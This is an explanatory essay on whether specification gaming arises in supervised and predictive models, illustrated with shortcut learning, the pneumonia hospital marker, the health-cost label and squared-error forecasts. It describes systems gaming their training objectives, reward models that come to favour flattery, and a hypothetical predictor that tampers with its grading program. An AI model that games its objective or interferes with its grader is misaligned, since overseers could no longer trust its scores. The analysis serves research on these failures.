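# Does specification gaming arise in purely supervised and predictive models?

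## What specification gaming is and why it is linked to reinforcement learning

Specification gaming is a failure in which an AI system does well on the objective its designers wrote down but misses the outcome they wanted. Most of the well-known cases come from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by strengthening whichever of its own behaviours earned more reward. Many other systems learn from existing data. An image classifier fits labels that people supplied, a forecasting model fits past outcomes, an imitation learner copies recorded actions, and a language model in its first stage of training predicts the next word of existing text. Does specification gaming arise in these systems too?

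Specification gaming does arise in purely supervised and predictive models, though not in every form. A model that only fits data can score well for the wrong reasons, because the data and the score are proxies for the intended goal. A forecast can also change the outcome it is later scored against, if people act on it. But these models lack the trial and error through which a reinforcement learner finds exploits that nobody showed it.

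The usual definition of specification gaming comes from a post by researchers at the AI company DeepMind. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". One of its examples is a boat in the video game Coast Runners. The designers wanted the agent, a system that chooses actions, to finish the race as quickly as possible. To make learning easier, they also rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the track. Racing then no longer earned the highest score, and the boat went in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly.

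Krakovna and colleagues attribute such behaviour to a misspecified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm. They also use "task specification" broadly, to include the choice of training environment as well as the reward. Both points weaken the link to reinforcement learning, since people can write a poor objective for any training method that needs one.

The reward for green blocks was a proxy, a measurable quantity that training or evaluation uses in place of what the designer wants. Supervised learning, which fits a model to given pairs of inputs and outputs, also uses proxies. Rudner and Toner (2021) give two examples in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a policy brief from Georgetown University. For an image classifier, making few mistakes on a particular set of labelled images is a proxy for classifying any image correctly. For a language model, predicting the next word of a text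 is a proxy for responding sensibly to any prompt. In both cases, training lowers a loss, a number that grows as the model's outputs get further from the supplied answers. Rudner and Toner treat loss functions and reward functions as roughly equivalent, except that designers want a small loss and a large reward.

### When a proxy can be gamed

The first formal definition dates from 2022, when Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when improving a proxy could make things worse. Take a proxy reward and a true reward, and write $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ for the total that a policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing actions) can expect under each. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, with

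$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

In words, some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the thing it stands for.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms, whose owner values each clean room equally. Suppose the proxy counts only the attic. A robot that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the owner's measure. If it switches to cleaning only the attic, it scores 1 on both, so the proxy score rises while the owner has one fewer clean room. If the proxy counts both the attic and the bedroom, no such switch is possible, provided the robot follows a fixed plan.

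The proxy becomes hackable if the robot can choose what to do by tossing a coin. Cleaning only the kitchen earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1, while tossing a coin between cleaning the attic and doing nothing averages 0.5 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all randomised policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. They add that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition requires only that such a pair of policies exists, and does not cover whether training will move from one to the other.

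Nothing in the definition needs an agent or an environment. Replace the two policies with two predictors, $f$ and $f'$, and the proxy with the training loss. In place of the true reward put the intended loss, meaning the average error on the cases the designer cares about, measured against the answers the designer really wants. Since lower is better for a loss, the signs flip:

$$L_{\text{train}}(f') < L_{\text{train}}(f) \quad \text{and} \quad L_{\text{intended}}(f') > L_{\text{intended}}(f).$$

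Moving from $f$ to $f'$ improves the training loss but makes the predictor worse for the designer's purpose. The general result also applies to predictors. The simplest form of its proof relies on a random mixture of two policies earning the weighted average of their rewards, and a random mixture of two predictors likewise has the weighted average of their losses. So there is normally some predictor that could game the loss. For example, a model that memorises the label of every training image minimises the training loss, but it may do worse on new images than a model that gets a few of the training images wrong.

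### How supervised training differs

If the same mathematics applies to supervised learning and reinforcement learning, the difference must lie in how training reaches a gamed solution. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of AI systems surprising their builders, contrasts supervised learning, which passively maps inputs to outputs, with reinforcement learning, which proceeds by trial and error. It describes models trained with reinforcement learning as exceptionally prone to hacking their objectives.

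Reinforcement learning differs from supervised learning partly in where the data come from. In ordinary supervised learning, people or instruments have already produced both the inputs and the answers. In self-supervised learning, the method behind next-word prediction, the training program hides the next word of a text and then reveals it as the answer. In the simplest form of imitation learning, the answers come from a demonstrator, such as a human driver whose steering becomes the label for each view of the road. A reinforcement learner produces its own data by acting and collecting reward, and the record of what it did is used for the next update.

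A reinforcement learner's outputs therefore affect the data it later learns from. A boat that turns back reaches a different stretch of water from one that sails on, so the experience that trains the policy changes as the policy does. By contrast, when a classifier mistakes a cat for a dog, its dataset stays the same.

Exploration probably matters most for gaming. A reinforcement learner tries actions that nobody has demonstrated, some of them at random, and training makes the ones that bring reward more likely. If a boat happens to turn back and hit the same green blocks twice, it collects the reward twice, and the turn becomes more likely. In supervised learning, the data already contain an answer for each input, and every update moves the model's output towards that answer. The model never tries out an answer to see what reward it will get.

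These differences are between training procedures, and a finished product may have gone through several. Developers now train large language models on text first and then use reinforcement learning to teach skills such as mathematics and coding. If a released chatbot games a test, we can't tell from that alone which stage was responsible.

### The assumption that fixed data are safe

The link to reinforcement learning is partly a matter of wording. NIST, the US standards agency, introduces reward hacking as a problem developers face when training models with reinforcement learning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as an agent exploiting a loophole in its reward function. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) uses "specification gaming" as another name for reward hacking and defines it as something a reinforcement-learning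 agent does. *Reward Hacking*, a University of Illinois lecture by Hasegawa-Johnson, treats the two terms the same way. Read strictly, such definitions exclude classifiers, however they behave, because a classifier has no reward to hack.

Other authors define specification gaming without reference to the training method. Rudner and Toner describe machine-learning algorithms in general as gaming whatever specification they receive. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) count an action as specification gaming if it scores highly on an evaluation function but developers or users did not intend it. They note in a footnote that people use "reward hacking" both narrowly, for exploiting a reward during reinforcement learning, and broadly, for exploiting any evaluation. Their experiments nonetheless lead them to attribute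 the behaviour to reinforcement learning. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, states that reinforcement learning is not necessary and cites a supervised model for detecting pneumonia.

It is clearer to use "specification gaming" for the general failure and "reward hacking" for cases where a system trained with reinforcement learning exploits its reward.

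Specification gaming is also linked to reinforcement learning because of an assumption that training on given answers removes the problem. This is a factual question, which definitions can't settle. Wei Dai wrote in a 2019 post, *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, that supervised training is safer because "we don't have to worry about reward hacking". Even some people who define specification gaming broadly express versions of this idea. Rudner and Toner write that learning from demonstrations circumvents specification problems, and Skalse and colleagues list imitation learning among the possible alternatives to optimising a reward.

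The best reason for the assumption is that a model fitted to fixed data has no environment to exploit. Dai's post concerns an oracle, a system that only answers questions. During training, a simple program compares the oracle's answer with a label, and nobody else sees the answer. If the answer also had no influence on the label, the oracle cannot affect what determines its score, unlike the boat, which could reach the green blocks. Dai listed this independence of the labels as a separate condition, one that people usually take for granted, and later revised the flat claim that reward hacking could not happen.

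In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a predictor whose training is "consequence-invariant", meaning that the objective and every update depend only on a fixed dataset and a prior (the probabilities assumed before seeing the data). Nothing that happens after deployment feeds back into training, so training cannot favour a predictor for the effects of its answers. A predictor that steers the world towards some harm could still appear, but only by accident. Bengio and colleagues argue that such accidents are rare because they would require coordinated errors across many questions. They prove a bound on the probability of getting a dangerous predictor, though the bound depends on that rarity and on assumptions about the training process.

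But their proposal requires more than ordinary text prediction. They find it plausible that a model trained to imitate human writing will also imitate human drives. To avoid this, they would label most sources in the dataset as claims that somebody made, and present only things like direct measurements and proven statements as fact.

I find no gap in the core of the argument as far as tampering goes.

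A model fitted to fixed data has no way to alter its score and no opportunity to find one. But people chose the examples, labels and loss, and the function that best fits those choices may not be the one they wanted. These choices are the specification, in the broad sense that Krakovna and colleagues give to "task specification". In practice, the data may also not be fixed, as when an organisation retrains a forecasting model on outcomes that its earlier forecasts influenced.

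### What counts as gaming

Three questions decide whether a case is specification gaming, whatever the training method:

1. Does the model score well by the stated objective?
2. Does it miss the intended outcome?
3. Did training prefer this solution because it scores well?

A model that scores badly on its own objective is just bad at the task, and one that scores well by an unusual method but still delivers what the designer wanted has found a new solution. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues roughly stop at these two criteria, an unintended action and a high score. The question about training rules out coincidence. If a classifier has a harmful quirk that doesn't affect its loss, the quirk may need fixing, but the objective did not produce it. One way to check whether the objective produced a behavior is to change the objective and hold everything else constant. A boat that circles green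 blocks, for example, gains nothing by it once the reward for them is removed. This test is harder to apply to shortcuts, which are rules that work on the training data but fail in other cases where the intended rule would work. Researchers disagree about whether shortcuts count as specification gaming.

A behavior can count as specification gaming whether or not the model represents the score or pursues it. The boat agent, for example, need not have had any concept of points. NIST takes a similar view of cheating in evaluations, where breaching the evaluator's intent undermines the measurement regardless of what the model understood or should have understood.

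The separate question still matters because two models can behave alike in training and differ later. The discussion under Dai's post distinguishes a model that minimises the real distance between its answer and the label from one that minimises whatever number the grading computer reports. The two give the same answers as long as neither has a chance to tamper, so the training score cannot distinguish them. Given a chance, only the second would interfere with the grading computer. In supervised training, the model itself would have to search for such a chance, since the training procedure does not explore.

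Goal misgeneralisation is a different failure, in which the objective was correct on the training data but the model competently pursues a wrong one in new situations. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines it for any learning method and requires only that the behaviour fit the unintended goal, not that the model contain a representation of it.

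## Shortcut learning: rules that fit the data and miss the task

Specification gaming is hardest to tell apart from goal misgeneralisation when a model learns a shortcut. The standard example is a classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them. Most photographs of cows show grass, so the rule usually works, but it fails when the cow is on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) grouped many failures of this sort under the name "shortcut learning".

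Shortcuts have two main causes. Sometimes the shortcut is the rule that scores best on the training data. At other times the intended rule would score better, but training reaches the shortcut first because the shortcut is simpler.

### How minimising average loss selects a shortcut

Suppose a designer wants a classifier to tell cows from camels by their shape. The classifier receives only two cues, shape and background, and each points to one of the two animals. Shape points to the right animal in 90% of the training images, because some animals are partly hidden. The background, grass or sand, points to the right animal in 95%. Half the images show cows, every label is correct, and within each class the two cues err independently.

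Write $y=+1$ for a cow and $y=-1$ for a camel, and let $b$ and $s$ be $+1$ or $-1$ according to which animal the background and the shape point to. Bayes' rule then gives the log-odds that the image shows a cow:

$$\ln\frac{P(y=+1\mid b,s)}{P(y=-1\mid b,s)} = b\,\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} + s\,\ln\frac{0.90}{0.10} = 2.94\,b + 2.20\,s.$$

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, a loss that grows as the model gives the correct answer a lower probability. The average loss is lowest when the model's predicted odds match these odds, so training moves the weights of the two cues towards $\ln 19 = 2.94$ and $\ln 9 = 2.20$, whichever cue the designer intended the model to use.

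The classifier always gives the answer that the background points to, because the background's weight (2.94) is larger than the other cue's (2.20). Its confidence is more than 99% when the cues agree, since their weights add up to 5.14, and 68% when they disagree.

When the cues disagree, following the background is the right policy on the training distribution. They disagree in 14% of images, with the background right in 9.5% and the shape in 4.5%, so a classifier that followed the shape in these cases would drop from 95% accuracy to 90%. Average loss is also lower for a model that uses only background (0.20) than for one that uses only shape (0.33), and it is lowest for the best combination of both (0.12).

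In a zoo where cows and camels are each as likely to stand on grass as on sand, the classifier still answers by background and is right 50% of the time, while the shape rule would still be right 90% of the time. Switching from the shape rule to the background rule therefore lowers the training error from 10% to 5% but raises the error the designer cares about from 10% to 50%, which satisfies the two inequalities that define a hackable loss.

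More data of the same kind does not help, because it only makes the estimates of 2.94 and 2.20 more precise. A different mix of data changes the weights. If cows on sand and camels on grass are common enough that the background agrees with the label less than 90% of the time, the model follows shape when the two cues conflict, and at 50% agreement the background gets no weight. Geirhos and colleagues report the same of real datasets, where shortcut opportunities remain even when the dataset grows by orders of magnitude, because the larger dataset has systematic biases of its own.

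### Why a held-out test set does not reveal it

Developers usually test a classifier on held-out images, which they pick at random before training, so these images come from the same distribution as the training images. This test catches a model that has memorised its training labels, but it cannot catch the background rule, which also scores 95% on the held-out images. A developer who picks models by test score would choose the background rule over the shape rule.

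In a small demonstration, Geirhos and colleagues trained a network to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. Shape, location and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) would each have solved the task, so testing on similar pictures could not show which one the network used. When they changed the locations, the network's accuracy fell to chance.

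In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) trained classifiers on clips in which the target sound always came with a second one, such as applause with laughter, then tested each classifier on clips with and without the second sound. Their score averages the recall on target and non-target clips, so guessing gives 0.5. The classifier for liquid sounds, which came with female speech in training, scored 0.847 with speech present and 0.579 without it. The scores for birds, cars and applause also fell significantly. But the classifier trained on dog barks paired with clock sounds scored about the same either way (0.791 and 0.797), so a correlation in the data does not guarantee that a model will use it.

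### The hospital marker

The best-known medical case comes from Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018). In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, they trained networks on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the NIH Clinical Center, and also tested them on X-rays from a third, in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

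Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and 1.2% of those from NIH, so ranking the X-rays by hospital alone predicted pneumonia with an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on X-rays from both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the same two, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

The networks could easily have learned to recognize the hospital. Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify where each X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of those from Mount Sinai and the NIH. One strong clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. But removing the token would not have hidden the hospital, since most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify it.

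The score of 0.931 was misleading even at the two training hospitals. The same network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone. A doctor at Mount Sinai sees only Mount Sinai patients, so knowing the hospital doesn't help the doctor tell which patients are sick.

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every group had the same overall rate of pneumonia, but the cases were split differently between the hospitals. When the two hospitals had equal rates, the network scored 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had pneumonia, the score rose to 0.899 on the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The rise is well established, but the fall is less certain because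 the Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia.

Models that detect Covid-19 from chest X-rays had the same problem. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that models with high scores on held-out X-rays lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. The researchers had expected a dataset from a single region to contain fewer spurious correlations, but models trained on such a dataset showed the same drop.

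### Networks learn simple features first

The cow classifier has the best possible weights for its data, but real networks may not. They learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in small steps that lower the loss, and they learn simple features sooner than complex ones. This tendency, called simplicity bias, can produce a shortcut even when the intended rule would fit the training data perfectly.

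LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved this for a small two-layer network in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, all $+1$ or $-1$. The correct label is $y=-x_1x_2$, the "exclusive or" (XOR) of the first two numbers, which is $+1$ if they differ and $-1$ if they are equal. Neither number alone predicts the label, so the network has to combine them. The third number, $x_3$, is the shortcut. It equals the label in a fraction $1-\lambda$ of the examples and is its opposite in the rest. The other numbers are noise. The network trains on fresh batches of examples, so it has no fixed set to memorise.

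The theorem covers shortcuts that are almost always right, with $\lambda$ much smaller than $1/\ln d$. As $d$ grows, with high probability, the trained network's accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and 0% on examples where it does not. This happens even though the intended rule is right on every example and the network is trained on about as much data as it would need to learn that rule if the shortcut were absent.

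The proof follows training through these phases:

- **Phase Ia** is very short. In each neuron, the weight on $x_3$ takes the same sign as the neuron's output weight, so that the two reinforce each other.
- **Phase Ib** is also short. The weight on $x_3$ grows exponentially. The XOR weights grow at a similar rate, but the initial push they get is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$. By the end the network's answer is simply $x_3$ on nearly every input.
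- **Phase II** takes up most of training. The network is now confidently right on the examples where the shortcut works, and an example that the network already gets right contributes little to the next update. The counterexamples would still push towards XOR, but they are too rare, and the XOR weights barely grow.

During Phase II the weight $w$ on the shortcut changes at each step by roughly

$$\eta\, w\,\bigl(1-\lambda-\psi(\bar\gamma)\bigr),$$

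where $\eta$ is the step size and $\psi(\bar\gamma)$ is the confidence, between 0 and 1, that the network places in the shortcut. Growth stops when that confidence equals $1-\lambda$, the shortcut's actual accuracy. For a shortcut that is right 95% of the time, the log-odds at that point are $\ln 19$, the same as the background's weight in the cow example.

How far this carries over to ordinary data depends on the share of counterexamples, $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ stays fixed instead of shrinking as $d$ grows, the weight on the shortcut can overshoot its stopping point and then fall, so the network can then learn XOR. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations with $d=100$, the shortcut still dominated when 10% of examples were counterexamples, but with a large enough share the network eventually classified both groups correctly. Even then it kept the shortcut in a separate set of neurons. For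 an idealised single neuron, they derive the rate at which the XOR weight grows after the neuron has learned the shortcut, $2\lambda(1-\lambda)\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$. This rate is about 0.40 with 10% counterexamples and 0.09 with 1%, so the neuron learns XOR much more slowly when counterexamples are rare.

In experiments on coloured digits, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, found the same order of learning, with a network learning the colour almost at once and the digit only later. Smaller training batches, which make the updates noisier, reduced its reliance on colour. They also prove that computing each update from the whole dataset favours the shortcut while small batches favour the intended feature, though they assume that the network already contains a separate part for each. LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem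 requires large batches, so the two results need not conflict.

### Where in a network shortcuts form

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured which parts of an image network are responsible for shortcut learning. In one experiment, they blended a handwritten digit into the corner of each photograph. The digit was random in the clean data, but in the skewed data it matched the photograph's class in almost every image. ResNet-18, a common image network, misclassified 4.3% of clean test images after training on clean data, 11.5% after training with 15 in 16 images skewed, and 25.3% after training with 127 in 128 skewed.

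They then divided each network into six consecutive blocks and trained some blocks on clean images and the rest on skewed ones. If training the early blocks on clean images removes much of the extra error, those blocks had been encoding the shortcut. If the error persists when only the later blocks are trained on clean images, the early blocks had lost the features needed for the intended rule.

No single block accounted for the shortcut. In most cases, the networks did nearly all of the encoding before the last block, at a depth that depended on the cue. They encoded the digit earlier than a correlation between gender and hair colour in photographs of faces, which they picked up mainly in the fifth block. They lost the intended features mostly at the end of the network. Across three datasets and four types of network, training only the last layer on clean images removed 67% to 88% of the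 extra error.

So most of the information needed for the intended rule was still in the network, but the last layer was not using it. The networks may have learned this information during their earlier training on a large general image collection. Still, the result is consistent with the XOR simulations, where one network contained both the shortcut and the intended rule.

### Vision encoders that detect the camera

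In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (August 2026) traced shortcuts to marks that, unlike grass and metal tokens, people generally can't see. They studied vision encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers that other programs use for classification or search. Earlier work had shown that these numbers reveal how a photograph was taken or processed, including the camera model and the amount of JPEG compression. Stojnić and colleagues asked why an encoder trained to recognise objects would record this.

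They attribute this to a correlation between the camera and the subject of the photo. In a large set of captioned web images, for example, football pictures tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. They measured such associations with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. Between object class and JPEG settings, it was only 0.047 in ImageNet-1k and 0.067 in the larger ImageNet-21k. Encoders trained on ImageNet-21k were still consistently more sensitive to such traces, but their training also differed in other small ways, so this comparison could not establish the cause.

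In a controlled experiment, they assigned one of 22 combinations of JPEG settings to each ImageNet class. They recompressed every training image with either its class's combination or a random one, and varied the share that got the class's combination from 0 to 100%. With no correlation between settings and class, the network's features predicted the JPEG settings barely better than chance. As the correlation rose, the features predicted the settings better, and accuracy on the original test images eventually fell. But accuracy rose on test images recompressed in the same way as the training images, so the usual held-out test would have hidden this drop.

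They repeated the exercise with camera data from the captioned images, training networks on three subsets of 6.4 million images each. The association between topic and camera settings was 0.396, 0.255 and 0.166 in the three subsets. The networks recognised objects less well as the association got stronger, and the one trained on the strongest association was also the most affected by the camera.

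The effect exists in unaltered data but is modest. A network trained on ordinary ImageNet picked the right camera maker out of nine 23.8% of the time, where random guessing gives 11%. Its object recognition accuracy changed by 2.7 percentage points depending on whether the test image's compression matched that of the reference images of the right class or of the wrong classes. Encoders that learn without labels, by matching altered copies of the same image, were less sensitive to the camera. They were still affected because both copies carry the same traces.

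### Whether shortcuts are specification gaming

The argument against counting shortcuts as gaming is that if the loss was right, the failure is goal misgeneralisation in the sense of Shah and colleagues. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of a game in which an agent earns a reward if and only if it collects a coin. The reward was right, but the coin was always at the end of the level during training, and the agent learned to go there. By the same reasoning, the cow classifier's loss was also right. Every label was correct, and anyone asked to label a cow on a beach would have written "cow". The classifier failed because the training data covered too few situations, and the remedy is better coverage.

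The other view is that the dataset is part of the specification. Krakovna and colleagues already count the training environment as part of the specification. Geirhos and colleagues say a dataset is useful only as long as it is a good proxy for the ability its makers care about, and they list reward hacking as one form of shortcut learning. Dharna and colleagues sort their cases into gaming the training signal and breaking the constraints of the environment, but note that these categories overlap.

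Published usage does not reliably distinguish shortcut learning from reward hacking. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) treats reward hacking, goal misgeneralisation and shortcut learning as names for much the same behaviour. It discusses reward models, which learn from human judgements to score a chatbot's answers and can come to reward length or flattery instead of quality.

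The disagreement is about what counts as the specification of a supervised task. It could be the labellers' judgement, which covers cows on beaches and was correct all along, or the set of labelled examples, which doesn't cover them. The second answer is closer to how training works. In reinforcement learning, a rule that a coin earns a point also applies in levels the agent never visits, so we can call the reward correct and the training levels unrepresentative. Supervised learning has no such rule. Cross-entropy is the same formula for cows and for tumours, so the designer specifies what a cow is only through the labelled examples.

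Even if we count the dataset as part of the specification, not every shortcut passes the three-part test (a high score, a missed outcome, and a solution that training selected for its score). All of the shortcuts described here score well on their own data, but they miss the intended outcome only if the designer wanted something that the data did not measure. A cow classifier that will only see photographs from the same source does better by using the background. The pneumonia network misses the intended outcome even on data from the hospitals it was trained on, because its makers wanted to find sick patients and much of its score came from recognising the hospital.

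The cases separate on the question of what training preferred:

| Training data | Example | Did the score favour the shortcut? |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut beats the intended rule | Cows and camels; pneumonia | Yes |
| Shortcut and intended rule tie | Stars and moons; the coin | No, the score was indifferent |
| Intended rule beats the shortcut | XOR | Only early in training |

A shortcut is specification gaming when it scores better than the intended rule. The pneumonia experiment comes close to the ideal check for this, because it changed how strongly the hospital predicted the disease but kept the network and the overall rate of disease the same. The recompression experiment did the same for JPEG settings. When the two rules score equally, something other than the score, such as the network's architecture, determines which one the network learns. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional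 network, a type that treats all parts of an image alike, could not have used location to tell the stars from the moons. Such cases are better called goal misgeneralisation. In the XOR task, the intended rule scores best but training fails to find it, so the fault lies with the optimisation. Real datasets can mix all of these, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also allows that a flawed objective and goal misgeneralisation can occur together.

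The classification matters because the remedies differ. If training fails to find a better rule, longer training, smaller batches or a different architecture may find it. If the shortcut is the best rule for the data, better optimisation only brings the weights closer to 2.94 and 2.20. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes a similar point about agents that plan. If an agent has learned the wrong goal, improving its model of the world makes it pursue that goal more competently.

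When a shortcut scores better on the training data than the intended rule, developers need to change the data or the objective. They can add counterexamples, balance the data sources, or alter the images so that the cue disappears. When Stojnić and colleagues added blurring, colour changes and conversion to grey during training, the distracting effect of JPEG compression fell from 2.7 to 1.4 points, but accuracy also fell, from 78.2% to 77.3%.

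Unlike reward hacking, shortcut learning is also limited to cues that are already in the classifier's training examples. A developer can therefore, in principle, look for the exploit before training begins, but they would have to know what to look for, and few people would have thought to check the compression settings.

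## Labels and loss functions that measure the wrong thing

Sometimes the label records the wrong quantity, or the loss favours the wrong sort of answer. Better training does not help in these cases, because it brings the model closer to the wrong target. This differs from a shortcut, where the labels are correct but the inputs are misleading.

### A health model that predicted cost

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product. It used a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not race, to predict the cost of the patient's care the following year. The hospital in the study used this prediction as a measure of need.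 Its programme automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their later costs and health. The model predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, later care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, and White patients had 3.8. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of conditions, probably because of obstacles such as poor transport and low trust in the health system. A model that predicted cost accurately therefore had to understate Black patients' needs, even though it never received their race.

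With enough data, a good cost model approaches $E[C\mid X]$, the average cost $C$ of patients with claims record $X$. The programme needed $E[H\mid X]$, where $H$ is how ill those patients will be. More claims data would have improved only the estimate of $E[C\mid X]$.

To see how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data that differed only in the outcome they predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

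| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The model trained on total cost did best on cost and worst on illness. Only the label differed, so the objective produced the failure.

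The same study also reports a larger rise in the share of Black patients, from 17.7% to 46.5%, but that figure comes from a simulation. The simulation replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. The result shows how large the gap in health was, and retraining on a new label would not necessarily close all of it.

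The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers kept the model and its inputs but switched to a label that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

Cost was a defensible choice of label. The programme existed partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries had compared the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the label would have passed a conventional validity check. The model would have worked if the hospital had wanted only a forecast of spending, but it failed at its stated purpose of finding patients with complex health needs.

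Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that giving such a model more information can make it worse. Their example is arrests, which courts use as a proxy for crime. If two people have the same arrest record but only one is from a heavily policed neighbourhood, that person has probably committed fewer offences but is more likely to be arrested again. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, adding it to the model improves predictions of arrests but worsens predictions of crime. They prove that, for a model linear in the extra input, dropping that input improves predictions of the true outcome whenever its correlations with the proxy and with the true outcome, given the other inputs, have opposite signs.

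Zanger-Tishler and colleagues then trained two cost models on a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer's team had released. One used all 150 available inputs, including past spending and demographics, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year.

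The replacement label, a count of diagnosed conditions, may still understate the needs of people who see doctors less, because they get fewer diagnoses. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) reports that a model trained to predict doctors' diagnoses of diabetes underestimated the risk of diabetes in every group, most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) found that the errors of the cost proxy in the original data differed between patients in the programme and those outside it, though this probably leaves the main findings intact.

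*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a method for comparing candidate labels and reports that a sample of 1,024 patients was enough to identify the less biased one. Someone still has to think of the alternative labels and record them. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, consider this kind of bias harder to detect than others.

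### Why squared error produces blurred forecasts

A loss can favour the wrong answer even when every label accurately measures the right thing. Suppose ten units of rain will fall in cell A or cell B of a weather map, each with probability one half. A sharp forecast puts all ten units in A. If the rain falls there, the squared error is 0. If it falls in B, the forecast is off by ten in both cells, for a summed squared error of $10^2+10^2=200$. The expected squared error is therefore 100.

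A blurred forecast of five units in each cell is wrong by five in both cells whatever happens, so its error is always $5^2+5^2=50$. It scores twice as well as the sharp forecast, although five units in each cell is a pattern that never occurs. For a general forecast of $a$ units in A and $b$ in B, the expected error is

$$\tfrac12\left[(a-10)^2+b^2\right]+\tfrac12\left[a^2+(b-10)^2\right]=(a-5)^2+(b-5)^2+50,$$

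so training on enough such days leads to five and five. Even a forecast of no rain at all has an expected error of 100, the same as the sharp forecast. If the rain could fall in any of three cells with equal chance, the sharp forecast would do worse than the dry one, at 133 to 100, and an even split would score 67.

Meteorologists call this the double penalty because a misplaced storm counts as an error both where it was forecast and where it happened. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) shows why it affects small features most. By the paper's formula, misplacing a small storm system by 50 km is penalized more than a thousand times as heavily as misplacing a planet-sized wave of equal strength by the same distance. Once the position of a small feature is uncertain enough, leaving it out brings a smaller penalty than guessing where it will be.

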